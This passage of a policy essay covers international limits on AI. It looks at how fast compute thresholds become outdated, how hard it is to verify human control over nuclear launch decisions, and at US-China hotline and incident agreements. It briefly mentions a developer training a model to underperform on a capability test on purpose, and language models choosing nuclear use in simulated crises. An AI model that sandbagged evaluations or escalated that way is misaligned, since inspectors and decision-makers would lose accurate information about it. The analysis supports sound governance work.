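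A physical limit eventually helped nuclear arms control. A missile can lift only so much weight, so the number of warheads per launcher stopped rising. Any given AI capability must also require some minimum amount of computing, but nobody knows how low that minimum is.

### How a compute threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by the same factor r every year, the time it takes to fall from one level to another is:

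years = log(starting compute ÷ final compute) ÷ log(r)

A fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP is a hundredfold drop. If the amount falls threefold each year, this takes log(100) ÷ log(3), or about 4.2 years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
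| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years |

Those two levels come from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold a year, a capability that first required a prohibited run would be reachable without approval less than three years later.

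Evasion would become practical sooner than that. The draft allows up to 16 H100-class chips outside monitored buildings. At 3.5×10^19 operations a day each, they would perform about 2×10^23 operations in a year. Using them for a year-long training run would break the rules, but inspectors would have little chance of noticing. A capability that takes 10^24 operations to train today could be trained in such a run after about 18 months at the threefold rate, or 11 months at the sixfold rate.

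Scher and colleagues expect this decay. They would let governments change the thresholds later and would restrict research that makes training more efficient. Restricting research addresses the cause, but it is far harder to verify than a limit on chips. A better algorithm can start as a few pages of mathematics, and the people who know it can take it to another employer or country.

A fixed ceiling on training compute still slows progress at the frontier as the technology advances. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together these equal a 12-fold yearly increase in compute. The ceiling stops the fourfold growth but leaves the threefold gain, so progress continues at 44 per cent of its original pace, measured on a logarithmic scale. It might slow further, because researchers need compute to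 test new algorithms.

Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls each year differ widely, partly because researchers hold different kinds of performance constant. One study may measure the compute a model needs to predict text equally well, while another measures the compute it needs to reach the same score in mathematics. A new training method can greatly improve a model's mathematics while hardly changing how well it predicts text. Some improvements also save much more compute in large models than in small ones, so experiments on small models may miss them.

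Researchers also disagree about how much compute to count. A developer can train a small model with little compute by using answers from a larger one, but the saving looks much smaller if the larger model's training counts too. It is also unsettled whether better training data counts as an improvement in algorithms. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some well-known models.

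For a treaty, the useful measure is how quickly the minimum resources needed to reproduce an existing capability fall, counting every legal short cut, including better data and help from existing models. This favours the higher estimates, since a government trying to evade a threshold would not care whether its savings came from a new algorithm or an existing model.

The rate may be rising. From August to October 2026, METR staff studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had become about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the reason, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If efficiency gains also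 doubled in pace, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, and the drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

Outsiders cannot check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder said the material was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research.

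### Whether speed makes limits more attractive

Governments might accept an imperfect limit if they feared falling behind. Daley argues that rivals may want mutual warning, which depends on neither side expecting a small lead to last. Fast progress can make a lead look temporary because a rival may catch up within months.

A simple calculation shows how far the doubt has to go. Let G be what a country gains by leading, L what it loses by trailing, and p its own estimate of its chance of leading. If a limit would keep the two countries level, and that outcome counts as zero, the country prefers the limit when:

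p × G < (1 − p) × L, or p < L ÷ (G + L)

If each government would lose twice as much by trailing as it would gain by leading, it prefers a limit as long as it puts its chance of leading below 67 per cent. Both would sign if they thought the odds were even, but both would refuse if each thought it had a 70 per cent chance of leading, even though they cannot both be right.

Lonergan draws the opposite conclusion in War on the Rocks. She expects rapid innovation and deep uncertainty about AI's military value to make great powers reluctant to accept any limits on its development. The uncertainty she describes is about the size of G and L, whereas Daley's is mainly about who will be ahead. A government unsure whether it will lead has a reason to accept limits as insurance, but one that does not know what leading is worth may prefer to find out before it commits.

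Public statements in both countries currently fit Lonergan's view better. She quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, likewise thinks Russia and China are very unlikely to negotiate while they believe they can outcompete the United States. The American decision on MIRVs is a warning about such confidence, since the Soviet Union caught up within about five years. But it also shows that the country in the lead may refuse a limit even when its lead will be brief.

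A shorter commitment would reduce the risk of signing. SALT I's limits on offensive weapons were meant to last five years, and an AI limit that expired after two years would let each government reconsider once it knew more. But the Oxford researchers who studied verification thought that serious checks on data centres would take five years to develop. A two-year limit would have to rely on simpler methods, such as declarations and visits to count chips.

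### Limits that governments can revise

A treaty could keep its threshold useful by lowering it on a fixed schedule. If the limit started at 10^26 FLOP and was divided by three every year, it would reach 10^24 in a little over four years. But the negotiators would have to guess the right rate. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall 216-fold in three years while the limit fell only 27-fold, leaving the limit eight times too high.

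Lowering a threshold also makes it harder to verify, because the limit then covers smaller clusters, which inspectors are more likely to miss. The schedule could not recall models that developers had already trained legally under an earlier limit.

An agreement between rivals depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. If every reduction needs both governments' consent, whichever one benefits from an outdated limit can block the reduction. If the limit falls automatically unless both agree to stop it, a government that objects can avoid the reduction only by breaking the treaty or leaving it. SALT II set a precedent for automatic reductions, but the two sides had settled its lower ceiling in advance, so neither had to accept a new scientific estimate of how dangerous a missile had become.

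Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, want to put revisable rules on the chips themselves. Ammann helped to develop the secure FlexHEG processor, which could also block prohibited work. An agreed number of governments could update its rules by sending new software. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that inspectors need this flexibility because they cannot schedule visits as they do for uranium. Nuclear inspectors can estimate a country's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, and visit often enough to detect an attempt. Nobody can predict as reliably when a training run will produce a dangerous capability.

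Software updates would shorten the time between a decision and its enforcement, but governments would still have to make the decision. If the agreement had only two members, a decision would require approval from both, which gives each a veto, or from only one, which neither would accept. Each government would also worry that the other could use the update system to disable its chips. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose publishing the design and requiring several parties to approve each update. That would help prevent secret changes, but each government would still be giving foreigners some control over equipment its economy needed.

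A standing technical body could handle changes that nobody foresaw. New START had a commission where either side could raise a new kind of strategic weapon, as Péczeli notes, and the two governments could then decide whether the treaty should cover it. The treaty's wording already covered some new weapons, such as a Russian glide vehicle launched from a long-range missile, because the missile itself was covered. But a commission works only if both governments are willing to use it, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

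An AI commission would face a harder scientific question because it would have to judge how quickly the compute needed for a capability was falling. Even when Anthropic invited METR in, METR could give only a wide range after 11 weeks. American and Chinese companies would have stronger reasons to withhold evidence from a joint commission than Anthropic had to withhold it from METR, but without that evidence the commission could not set a threshold that both sides trusted.

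Governments could also base the rules on what a model can do. For example, they might require certain safeguards for every model that passes a test of skill in cyberattacks, however little compute it took to train. Better algorithms would not weaken such a rule, but the tests would become outdated as models improved. Before its November update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test on purpose, and inspectors would need access to the model to find out.

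Testing also comes late. Daley points out that a monitoring system that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He still favours monitoring training compute for now, because a large run is visible as it happens, but he expects what governments monitor to change with the technology. A treaty could combine the two methods by using compute to decide which models must be tested, but it would need to keep lowering the compute threshold so that dangerous models did not escape testing.

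Rules on how governments use AI are the least affected by technical progress. For example, a promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons means the same thing however capable AI becomes, though rivals still have to decide whether to believe it. Péczeli recommends restricting the most destabilising uses instead of trying to stop development, often through political commitments, which need no ratification and are quick to adapt. She acknowledges that governments can abandon such commitments just as quickly, and that most include no verification.

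## Promises about human control and why they are hard to check

The United States and China promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control at President Biden's last meeting with President Xi, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. This was their first joint commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, but neither government can tell whether the other is keeping it.

### The statement of November 2024

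The two leaders did not issue a joint document. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the newsletter Pekingnology printed both in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. In the American version, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed" the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Chinese version has almost the same sentence, with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". In the American version, the leaders also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese version has no such sentence, so the only agreement on military AI that appears in both accounts is the one about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

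The idea came from the American side. In January 2021, a US government commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers declare that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The United States, Britain and France jointly made a similar commitment in August 2022. China had never made such a commitment before the Lima meeting, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

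At a press briefing that weekend, a reporter reminded Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that China had recently refused to sign a text with similar language at a summit in Seoul. Sullivan would not explain the change, saying only that the two sides now had an agreement they had lacked at Woodside a year earlier, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

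Sullivan later wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing, China would openly depart from its partner's position. Sullivan has an interest in making his negotiation look difficult, but China's refusal in Seoul supports his account.

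The AI talks that the United States and China held in Geneva in May 2024 may have contributed little to their later agreement on human control of nuclear arms. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in the Reuters report *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, wrote that the talks were not thought to have covered nuclear decisions. If so, they are weaker evidence that one small step leads to the next.

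The statement is not binding, as the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) pointed out a few days later. The statement defines no terms and gives neither government a right to ask how the other is carrying it out. When a reporter asked whether the incoming Trump administration would honour it, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. The long-term risk, he said, was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field. He presented the statement as a first step, saying "You need to start somewhere" and build from there, but he called this nuclear risk reduction, not arms control, and declined to predict further steps. In his later article he argues that AI needs "more innovative approaches than arms control", partly because algorithms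 are harder to count than missiles.

### What five governments have promised

All five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises now endorse human control in some form. The Arms Control Association has collected their statements, which differ in how much they cover:

| Country | Commitment | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions (2022) | Which actions are critical |
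| Britain | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) | What AI may do below the political level |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use (2022, with the United States and Britain) | Which actions are critical |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); humans take "ultimate responsibility" and control "all relevant weapons systems" (2025) | Which systems are relevant, and what role AI may play before the decision |
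| Russia | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by the top leadership (2026) | What AI may contribute to that judgement |

The American, British and French commitment of 2022 is the broadest because the word "informing" extends it to some of what happens before a leader decides. China's wording, from a November 2025 white paper on arms control, applies to military systems in general. But it refers to responsibility, which is weaker than control, since a government can hold a commander responsible for a choice that a machine effectively made.

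Russia took longest to state a position. In December 2024 it objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Su, Wan and colleagues still found no clear official Russian view on AI and nuclear weapons in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, their October 2025 report for the Stockholm institute SIPRI. Russia gave one in its report to the 2026 NPT conference.

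The United States also has a law on the subject. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, makes it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the President's decisions on nuclear use. This protects the steps officers must take to carry out the order after the President has decided. Unlike the 2022 policy, the law does not mention how the President is informed. The Trump administration repeated the broader policy in May 2026, but a later president could change that policy without asking Congress.

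The same section supports the use of AI in early warning networks, which detect incoming missiles. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation. The section has no penalties and does not require the armed forces to report how they use AI.

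The phrase "in the loop" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is in the loop if the weapon can attack only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can act alone but a person can stop it. Neither definition covers how the operator decides, so someone who approves every target a computer proposes is still in the loop. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found that nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions of their own and were not discussing how to apply the principle.

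### A procedure inside a secret system

Inspectors under New START could check a missile by looking under a cover and counting warheads. To check human control, inspectors would have to verify who sees a warning, what else that person can consult, how long that person has to decide, and what happens if they say no. This procedure is part of nuclear command and control, which is probably the most closely guarded system a nuclear-armed state has.

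Governments define the command system differently. Su and colleagues find that in China the term mainly means software for command and control, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for detecting attacks, planning, and directing forces. Chinese and American inspectors could therefore both ask to see "the command system" and mean different things.

This is an extreme case of the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector who learned how a launch order travels, and who takes over if the leader dies, would know where to strike to prevent retaliation. Inspections could therefore lead a government that feared such a strike to let officers launch sooner or to automate more of the process, which is what the promise is meant to prevent.

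### Orders, advice and warning data

A promise of human control could cover who gives the order, what AI advises, or which information AI selects from the warning data.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) reports that in every known nuclear command system, a national leader decides whether to launch and a chain of people passes the order to the launch crews. Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, knows of no serious proposal to give that decision to a computer. The decision is the part of nuclear command that the Lima statement clearly covers.

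AI software could compare possible responses in a nuclear crisis and recommend one. People tend to trust such recommendations too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Developers also have few real nuclear crises to train a system on. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that language models chose to use nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time in simulated crises run by King's College London. The essay cites this result mainly to argue that no government would use a model that way, but a model's advice can influence a leader who still makes the decision.

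Satellites and radars produce far more data than a person can read, so AI software has to select what to show. If it omits a real attack or reports one that isn't happening, the person deciding how to respond may reason carefully from false information.

Warning systems made such mistakes before modern AI. In 1983, a partly automated Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the simulated attack as real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as an actual attack.

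Lin's conclusion depends on how engineers connect the system. In 1979, officers checked directly with the warning sites, whose sensors showed no attack. Software with its own links to those sites might have detected the contradiction too. But a person can correct the software only with information that the software has not filtered.

Lin says it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings. He imagines a fully automated process that turns sensor data into a confident recommendation for the leader. The leader still decides, so the state has technically kept its promise, but the leader knows only the machine's output.

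A short deadline makes independent checking harder. The AI Frontiers essay estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could leave them less than 10.

### Two states with the same procedure

Suppose two states, A and B, have identical launch procedures. In each, software analyzes the warning data and recommends whether to launch. An officer reads the recommendation and must turn a key to launch. In this simplified example, the officer makes the final decision.

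In state A, the officer looks for other evidence and sometimes refuses the machine's recommendation, while in state B the officer always accepts it. Nobody ordered officers in state B to do this, but the machine has been right for years, and those who questioned it only delayed the exercise.

Both states keep the literal terms of a promise that a human controls the decision. If control requires a real possibility that the human will refuse, only state A keeps the promise. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they draw attention to this difference, though he admits they have no strict definition. Russia objects to "meaningful human control" because it lacks one. Negotiators who wanted to rule out what state B does would need a test of whether an officer was really deciding.

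An inspector would find the same manuals, keys and software in both countries. Past decisions would help little, because a careful officer also agrees with a machine that is usually right. Suppose the machine is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and officers in state A catch half of its errors. They then refuse once in 2,000 cases. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one refusal, the inspector would need records of about 6,000 cases:

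1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 ≈ 0.95

Planting deliberate errors would be a much better test. If inspectors planted ten false alarms in exercises and officers in state A had a one-half chance of catching each, the chance that they would miss all ten is 1 in 1,024. Officers in state B would miss all ten. Inspectors could therefore tell the two states apart with ten exercises, provided the officers did not know they were being tested.

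No nuclear power is likely to let a rival test its officers by feeding false attack data into its warning system. State B could also train its officers to refuse whenever foreigners were in the building. But each government could run the test on its own officers, and has a strong reason to, because its own people would suffer if a false alarm started a war. Testing would help it keep its promise, but it still could not prove to anyone else that it was doing so.

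Even the test with planted errors would not fully check the software's filtering. Officers in state A might catch every bad recommendation the inspectors planted and still never see an important radar signal that the software had discarded.

### Detargeting and no-first-use

Nuclear powers have made promises of this kind. After its first nuclear test in October 1964, China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982, and Russia abandoned it in 1993. Other governments could not verify either pledge by inspection, because a weapon meant for retaliation can also be used to strike first.

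In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May they would stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Clinton and China's President Jiang Zemin announced a similar agreement in June 1998. This "detargeting" meant missiles would no longer hold the coordinates of targets in the other country. It was supposed to make an accidental launch less dangerous.

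But a missile's target is only data, so a missile aimed at the ocean looks the same from a satellite as one aimed at a city, and a crew could restore the old coordinates in minutes or less. Neither agreement included inspections. A change to warning software would also be invisible from outside and could be made nearly as quickly.

The 1998 agreement is the closest precedent for the Lima statement. It involved the same two countries, and neither gave up any military capability. Twenty-six years later, they had still not agreed on any limits on their nuclear arsenals. Many other disputes contributed to that, so it does not prove that such promises never lead to limits. But anyone who expects the Lima statement to lead to limits has to explain why it should do better than the 1998 agreement.

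No-first-use pledges offer a more useful lesson, because outsiders can compare them with how a state arranges its forces. China is thought to have kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles for decades, which made its pledge easier to believe. India also has a no-first-use policy, but Su and colleagues report that some analysts doubt its restraint because it now stores certain missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews attach the warheads in advance and launch faster.

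The comparable evidence for human control is how much time a state gives its leaders to decide. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, so a government may plan to launch them on warning, before the attacking warheads arrive. Lin points out that a country without such missiles would run less risk from a false alarm, whatever software it used. He does not say whether the United States should scrap its own. A rival could confirm by satellite that a country had scrapped its silo missiles, as it could under SALT I.

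Su and colleagues find that states have kept their launch-on-warning plans, and American officials cite China's new missile silos as a sign that it may be adopting one. More silos could leave a person less time to question a warning, though they do not prove that AI will make the decision to launch.

### Ways to check part of the promise

Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with highly intrusive inspections. Satellites cannot detect software, and a determined state could disguise what its code does. Other researchers have looked for narrower facts that an outsider could confirm.

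Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, an early proposal for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, rejects the assumption that inspectors must read all of a system's software. He writes mainly about drones and other machines, and proposes an inspection in four steps:

1. The owner divides the system into "quarantine zones", which stay secret, and "verification zones", which inspectors may examine.
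2. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI.
3. They trace where the functions reserved for humans, such as firing a weapon, can receive instructions from.
4. If no instruction can come from a quarantine zone, and the verification zones contain no AI, they conclude that AI cannot control the function.

Engineers could separate the zones by leaving out any physical connection between them, or by adding a software checkpoint that blocks certain commands. A checkpoint might let a navigation system send coordinates to a weapon but stop it from sending an order to fire. Inspectors would need to understand only the checkpoint and the weapon controls rather than the whole drone.

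An owner could change the software after an inspection, so inspectors would record a cryptographic hash of it. This is a short code computed from the software, and even a small change produces a completely different code. Nobody can reconstruct the software from the hash, so an inspector can keep it without taking any secrets away.

For nuclear weapons, the method could in principle show whether an AI system can issue a valid launch order. This would be valuable because it could expose a fully automatic launch system. But states A and B would both pass, since in each country only an officer's key can start a launch.

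The method also fits nuclear weapons less well than drones. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state will keep its most secret technology out of the zones it opens, but the part of a nuclear command system that accepts launch orders is among the most secret. He admits that many existing systems would need substantial redesign, and that showing software to outsiders makes it easier to attack.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different kind of evidence in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A remotely operated weapon would keep a sealed record of what its operator saw and ordered. An outside body would hold a hash of each record, so the military could not rewrite it undetected before an investigation. The military could keep the record itself secret unless someone had reason to question an attack.

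Such records work best for weapons that armies use often. The record of a nuclear launch would come too late to help anyone, so inspectors would have to rely on records of exercises and false alarms. A record might show that an officer had 12 minutes, opened three sources of information and refused the recommendation. That would be better evidence than a key and a manual. But a state could stage its exercises, and a record of what the officer saw would not show what the software had left out.

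Governments could also exchange descriptions of their procedures without admitting inspectors. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang recommend separating early warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch. A person would have to carry information from one to the other, so a software error could not pass directly between them. Each government could tell the other where in the process that person works and what other information he or she can consult.

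Kimball goes further, proposing regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical talks on automatic barriers to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Su and colleagues note that the United States has already published parts of its approval process for nuclear plans, and that India has named the political council that alone can authorise nuclear use.

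A government could lie in such an exchange, but a specific statement is easier to disprove than a general one. Almost no evidence could contradict a promise as broad as maintaining "human control". If China said that two officers independently check every warning, a defector or a leaked manual could show that the claim was false.

### A promise that costs little to keep

Verification may be unnecessary if neither state wants to break the promise. The AI Frontiers essay argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Elected leaders trust their own judgement and would face a public outcry if they gave up the decision. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

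As evidence, the essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military had published, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. This offers limited reassurance, since an army is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects. The argument from self-interest is stronger because it does not depend on what either government publishes.

Keeping a promise of human control over nuclear decisions also reveals little about a government's reliability. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that China would keep a burdensome limit on AI. If China would keep the nuclear promise whether or not it would keep that limit, seeing it do so should leave their estimate at 50 per cent.

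Now suppose the promise required a real sacrifice, so that a reliable government would keep it 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 30 per cent. Seeing China keep it should raise the estimate to 75 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The estimate would rise only if the officials could see whether China had kept the promise. Keeping the Lima statement requires little sacrifice, and outsiders cannot see whether it is being kept, so it does not build the record of compliance that might make a later promise look less risky.

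The negotiation may have been more informative than the promise. If Sullivan is right, China accepted some diplomatic strain by departing from Russia's position, and American officials learned that it would do so for an agreement on AI. That is some evidence that China will negotiate, but not that it would accept a limit on something it wants.

Self-interest also gives countries more reason to keep some parts of human control than others. Leaders want to keep the power to give the order, but their armed forces want AI to process warnings faster, and Congress has endorsed that use. A promise to keep AI out of early warning would therefore require both countries to give up something their armed forces want, and keeping it would be a better sign of restraint. But to check it, an inspector would have to examine the warning software itself, which neither country is likely to allow.

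## Agreements that need no counting: hotlines, incident notices and shared testing

Some agreements require no inspection, and nuclear arms control began with several of them. The 1963 hotline agreement set no limits, and the test ban treaty that summer restricted where countries could explode nuclear devices but not how many weapons they could have. The superpowers did not agree to count each other's launchers until SALT I in 1972.

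The first nuclear agreements did not depend on counting weapons, which is a serious problem for the argument that a series of AI agreements cannot begin because AI has nothing to count. But the comparison supports the step-by-step approach only if early AI agreements can do what the early nuclear ones did, and if what those did helped bring about the later limits.

### How the first nuclear agreements worked

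During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent messages to Moscow by commercial telegram. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, says that the embassy gave them to a messenger and could only hope he went straight to the telegraph office. The hotline replaced this with teleprinters, which printed messages in each capital. Written messages gave translators time to work and left less room for misunderstanding than a telephone call.

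President Johnson used the hotline in June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Moscow could have taken this to mean that the United States was entering the war. Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow had some way to check his message against what the aircraft did.

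The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 turned this kind of message into a duty. Each government promised to notify the other of:

- any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war
- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk
- planned missile launches that would leave its own territory in the direction of the other country

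If a weapon was involved in an accident, its owner also had to try to make it harmless. Neither side could inspect the other's safeguards, but each could check the launch notices against its own radar data.

American and Soviet warships had followed and harassed each other for years, and some had collided, before the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. The agreement required ships watching the other navy to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. It banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missiles at a passing ship, and required captains to signal their intentions with agreed codes. The two navies met every year to review the incidents each had recorded.

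The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit the number of ships in either navy, and it needed no inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules. It also could not restrain a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over territorial waters.

All three arrangements worked partly because the country that received a message or met a foreign ship could often see for itself what was happening. Some AI incidents can also be observed directly, but many cannot.

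### Three inspections or seven

The test ban of 1963 did impose a limit, and it almost failed over the number of inspections to allow each year. Khrushchev's offer of three rested partly on a misunderstanding. He believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet official in 1962 that two to four would be enough. The negotiator denied this, and Washington was then asking for eight to ten. When the Americans came down only to seven, Khrushchev complained that he had already persuaded his ministers to accept three.

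The two sides also had not agreed on what an inspection would involve. The Americans wanted to discuss how large an area inspectors could search and who would choose the site. The Soviets wanted to settle the number of inspections first, so the talks stalled over whether to allow three or seven.

On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators completed the treaty that month. The parties did not have to agree on what to count, because a single explosion in the atmosphere is a violation. Such an explosion also scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect.

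The two countries then carried out hundreds of underground tests. They used some of them to develop the smaller warheads that later let one missile hit several targets. Underground testing, which needed intrusive checks, was also the activity that mattered most to the arms race.

Negotiators of AI agreements could try the same method by banning acts whose effects the victim can see and leaving out what happens inside laboratories. They could, for example, ban letting AI attack another country's nuclear command network. The victim would probably notice a damaging attack eventually, but unlike radioactive debris, the traces of a cyberattack often leave doubt about who was responsible.

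### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Official talks on AI safety had been suspended for two years when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). After the visit, the Chinese government confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports. The White House's fact sheet on the trip, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), described a broader aim, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

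Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first session in the United States in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). American officials had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The summit that followed produced the dialogue and the incident channel. The official American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It is nearly identical to the Chinese version except for the dialogue's name and the timing of the next exchange. The passages in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* show that the Americans promised it "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026".

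In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to move on to sharing ways of testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

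Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the White House had not released its own account by the following day.

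American officials then described two further understandings. On 20 November, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen, he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reports.

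The two governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. On 30 November, American agencies warned companies about growing risks of doing business in China, and Beijing accused the agencies of "smearing" the country. According to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

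### What the agreements leave undefined

Neither government has said what counts as an AI incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the line. The announcement also gave no starting date for the channel and did not list what information each side must share, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* in the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026).

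The channel's usefulness will depend on how an incident is defined. If the definition covers only events that both governments already consider serious, each can avoid an embarrassing notice by calling its own accident minor. If it covers any unexpected behaviour by an AI system, companies would produce far more reports than officials could read. The 1971 agreement dealt with this by using a test based on consequences, which was whether an event could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI agreement could require notice whenever a system had entered a foreign network that controls electricity, hospitals, banks or armed forces, whatever the cause.

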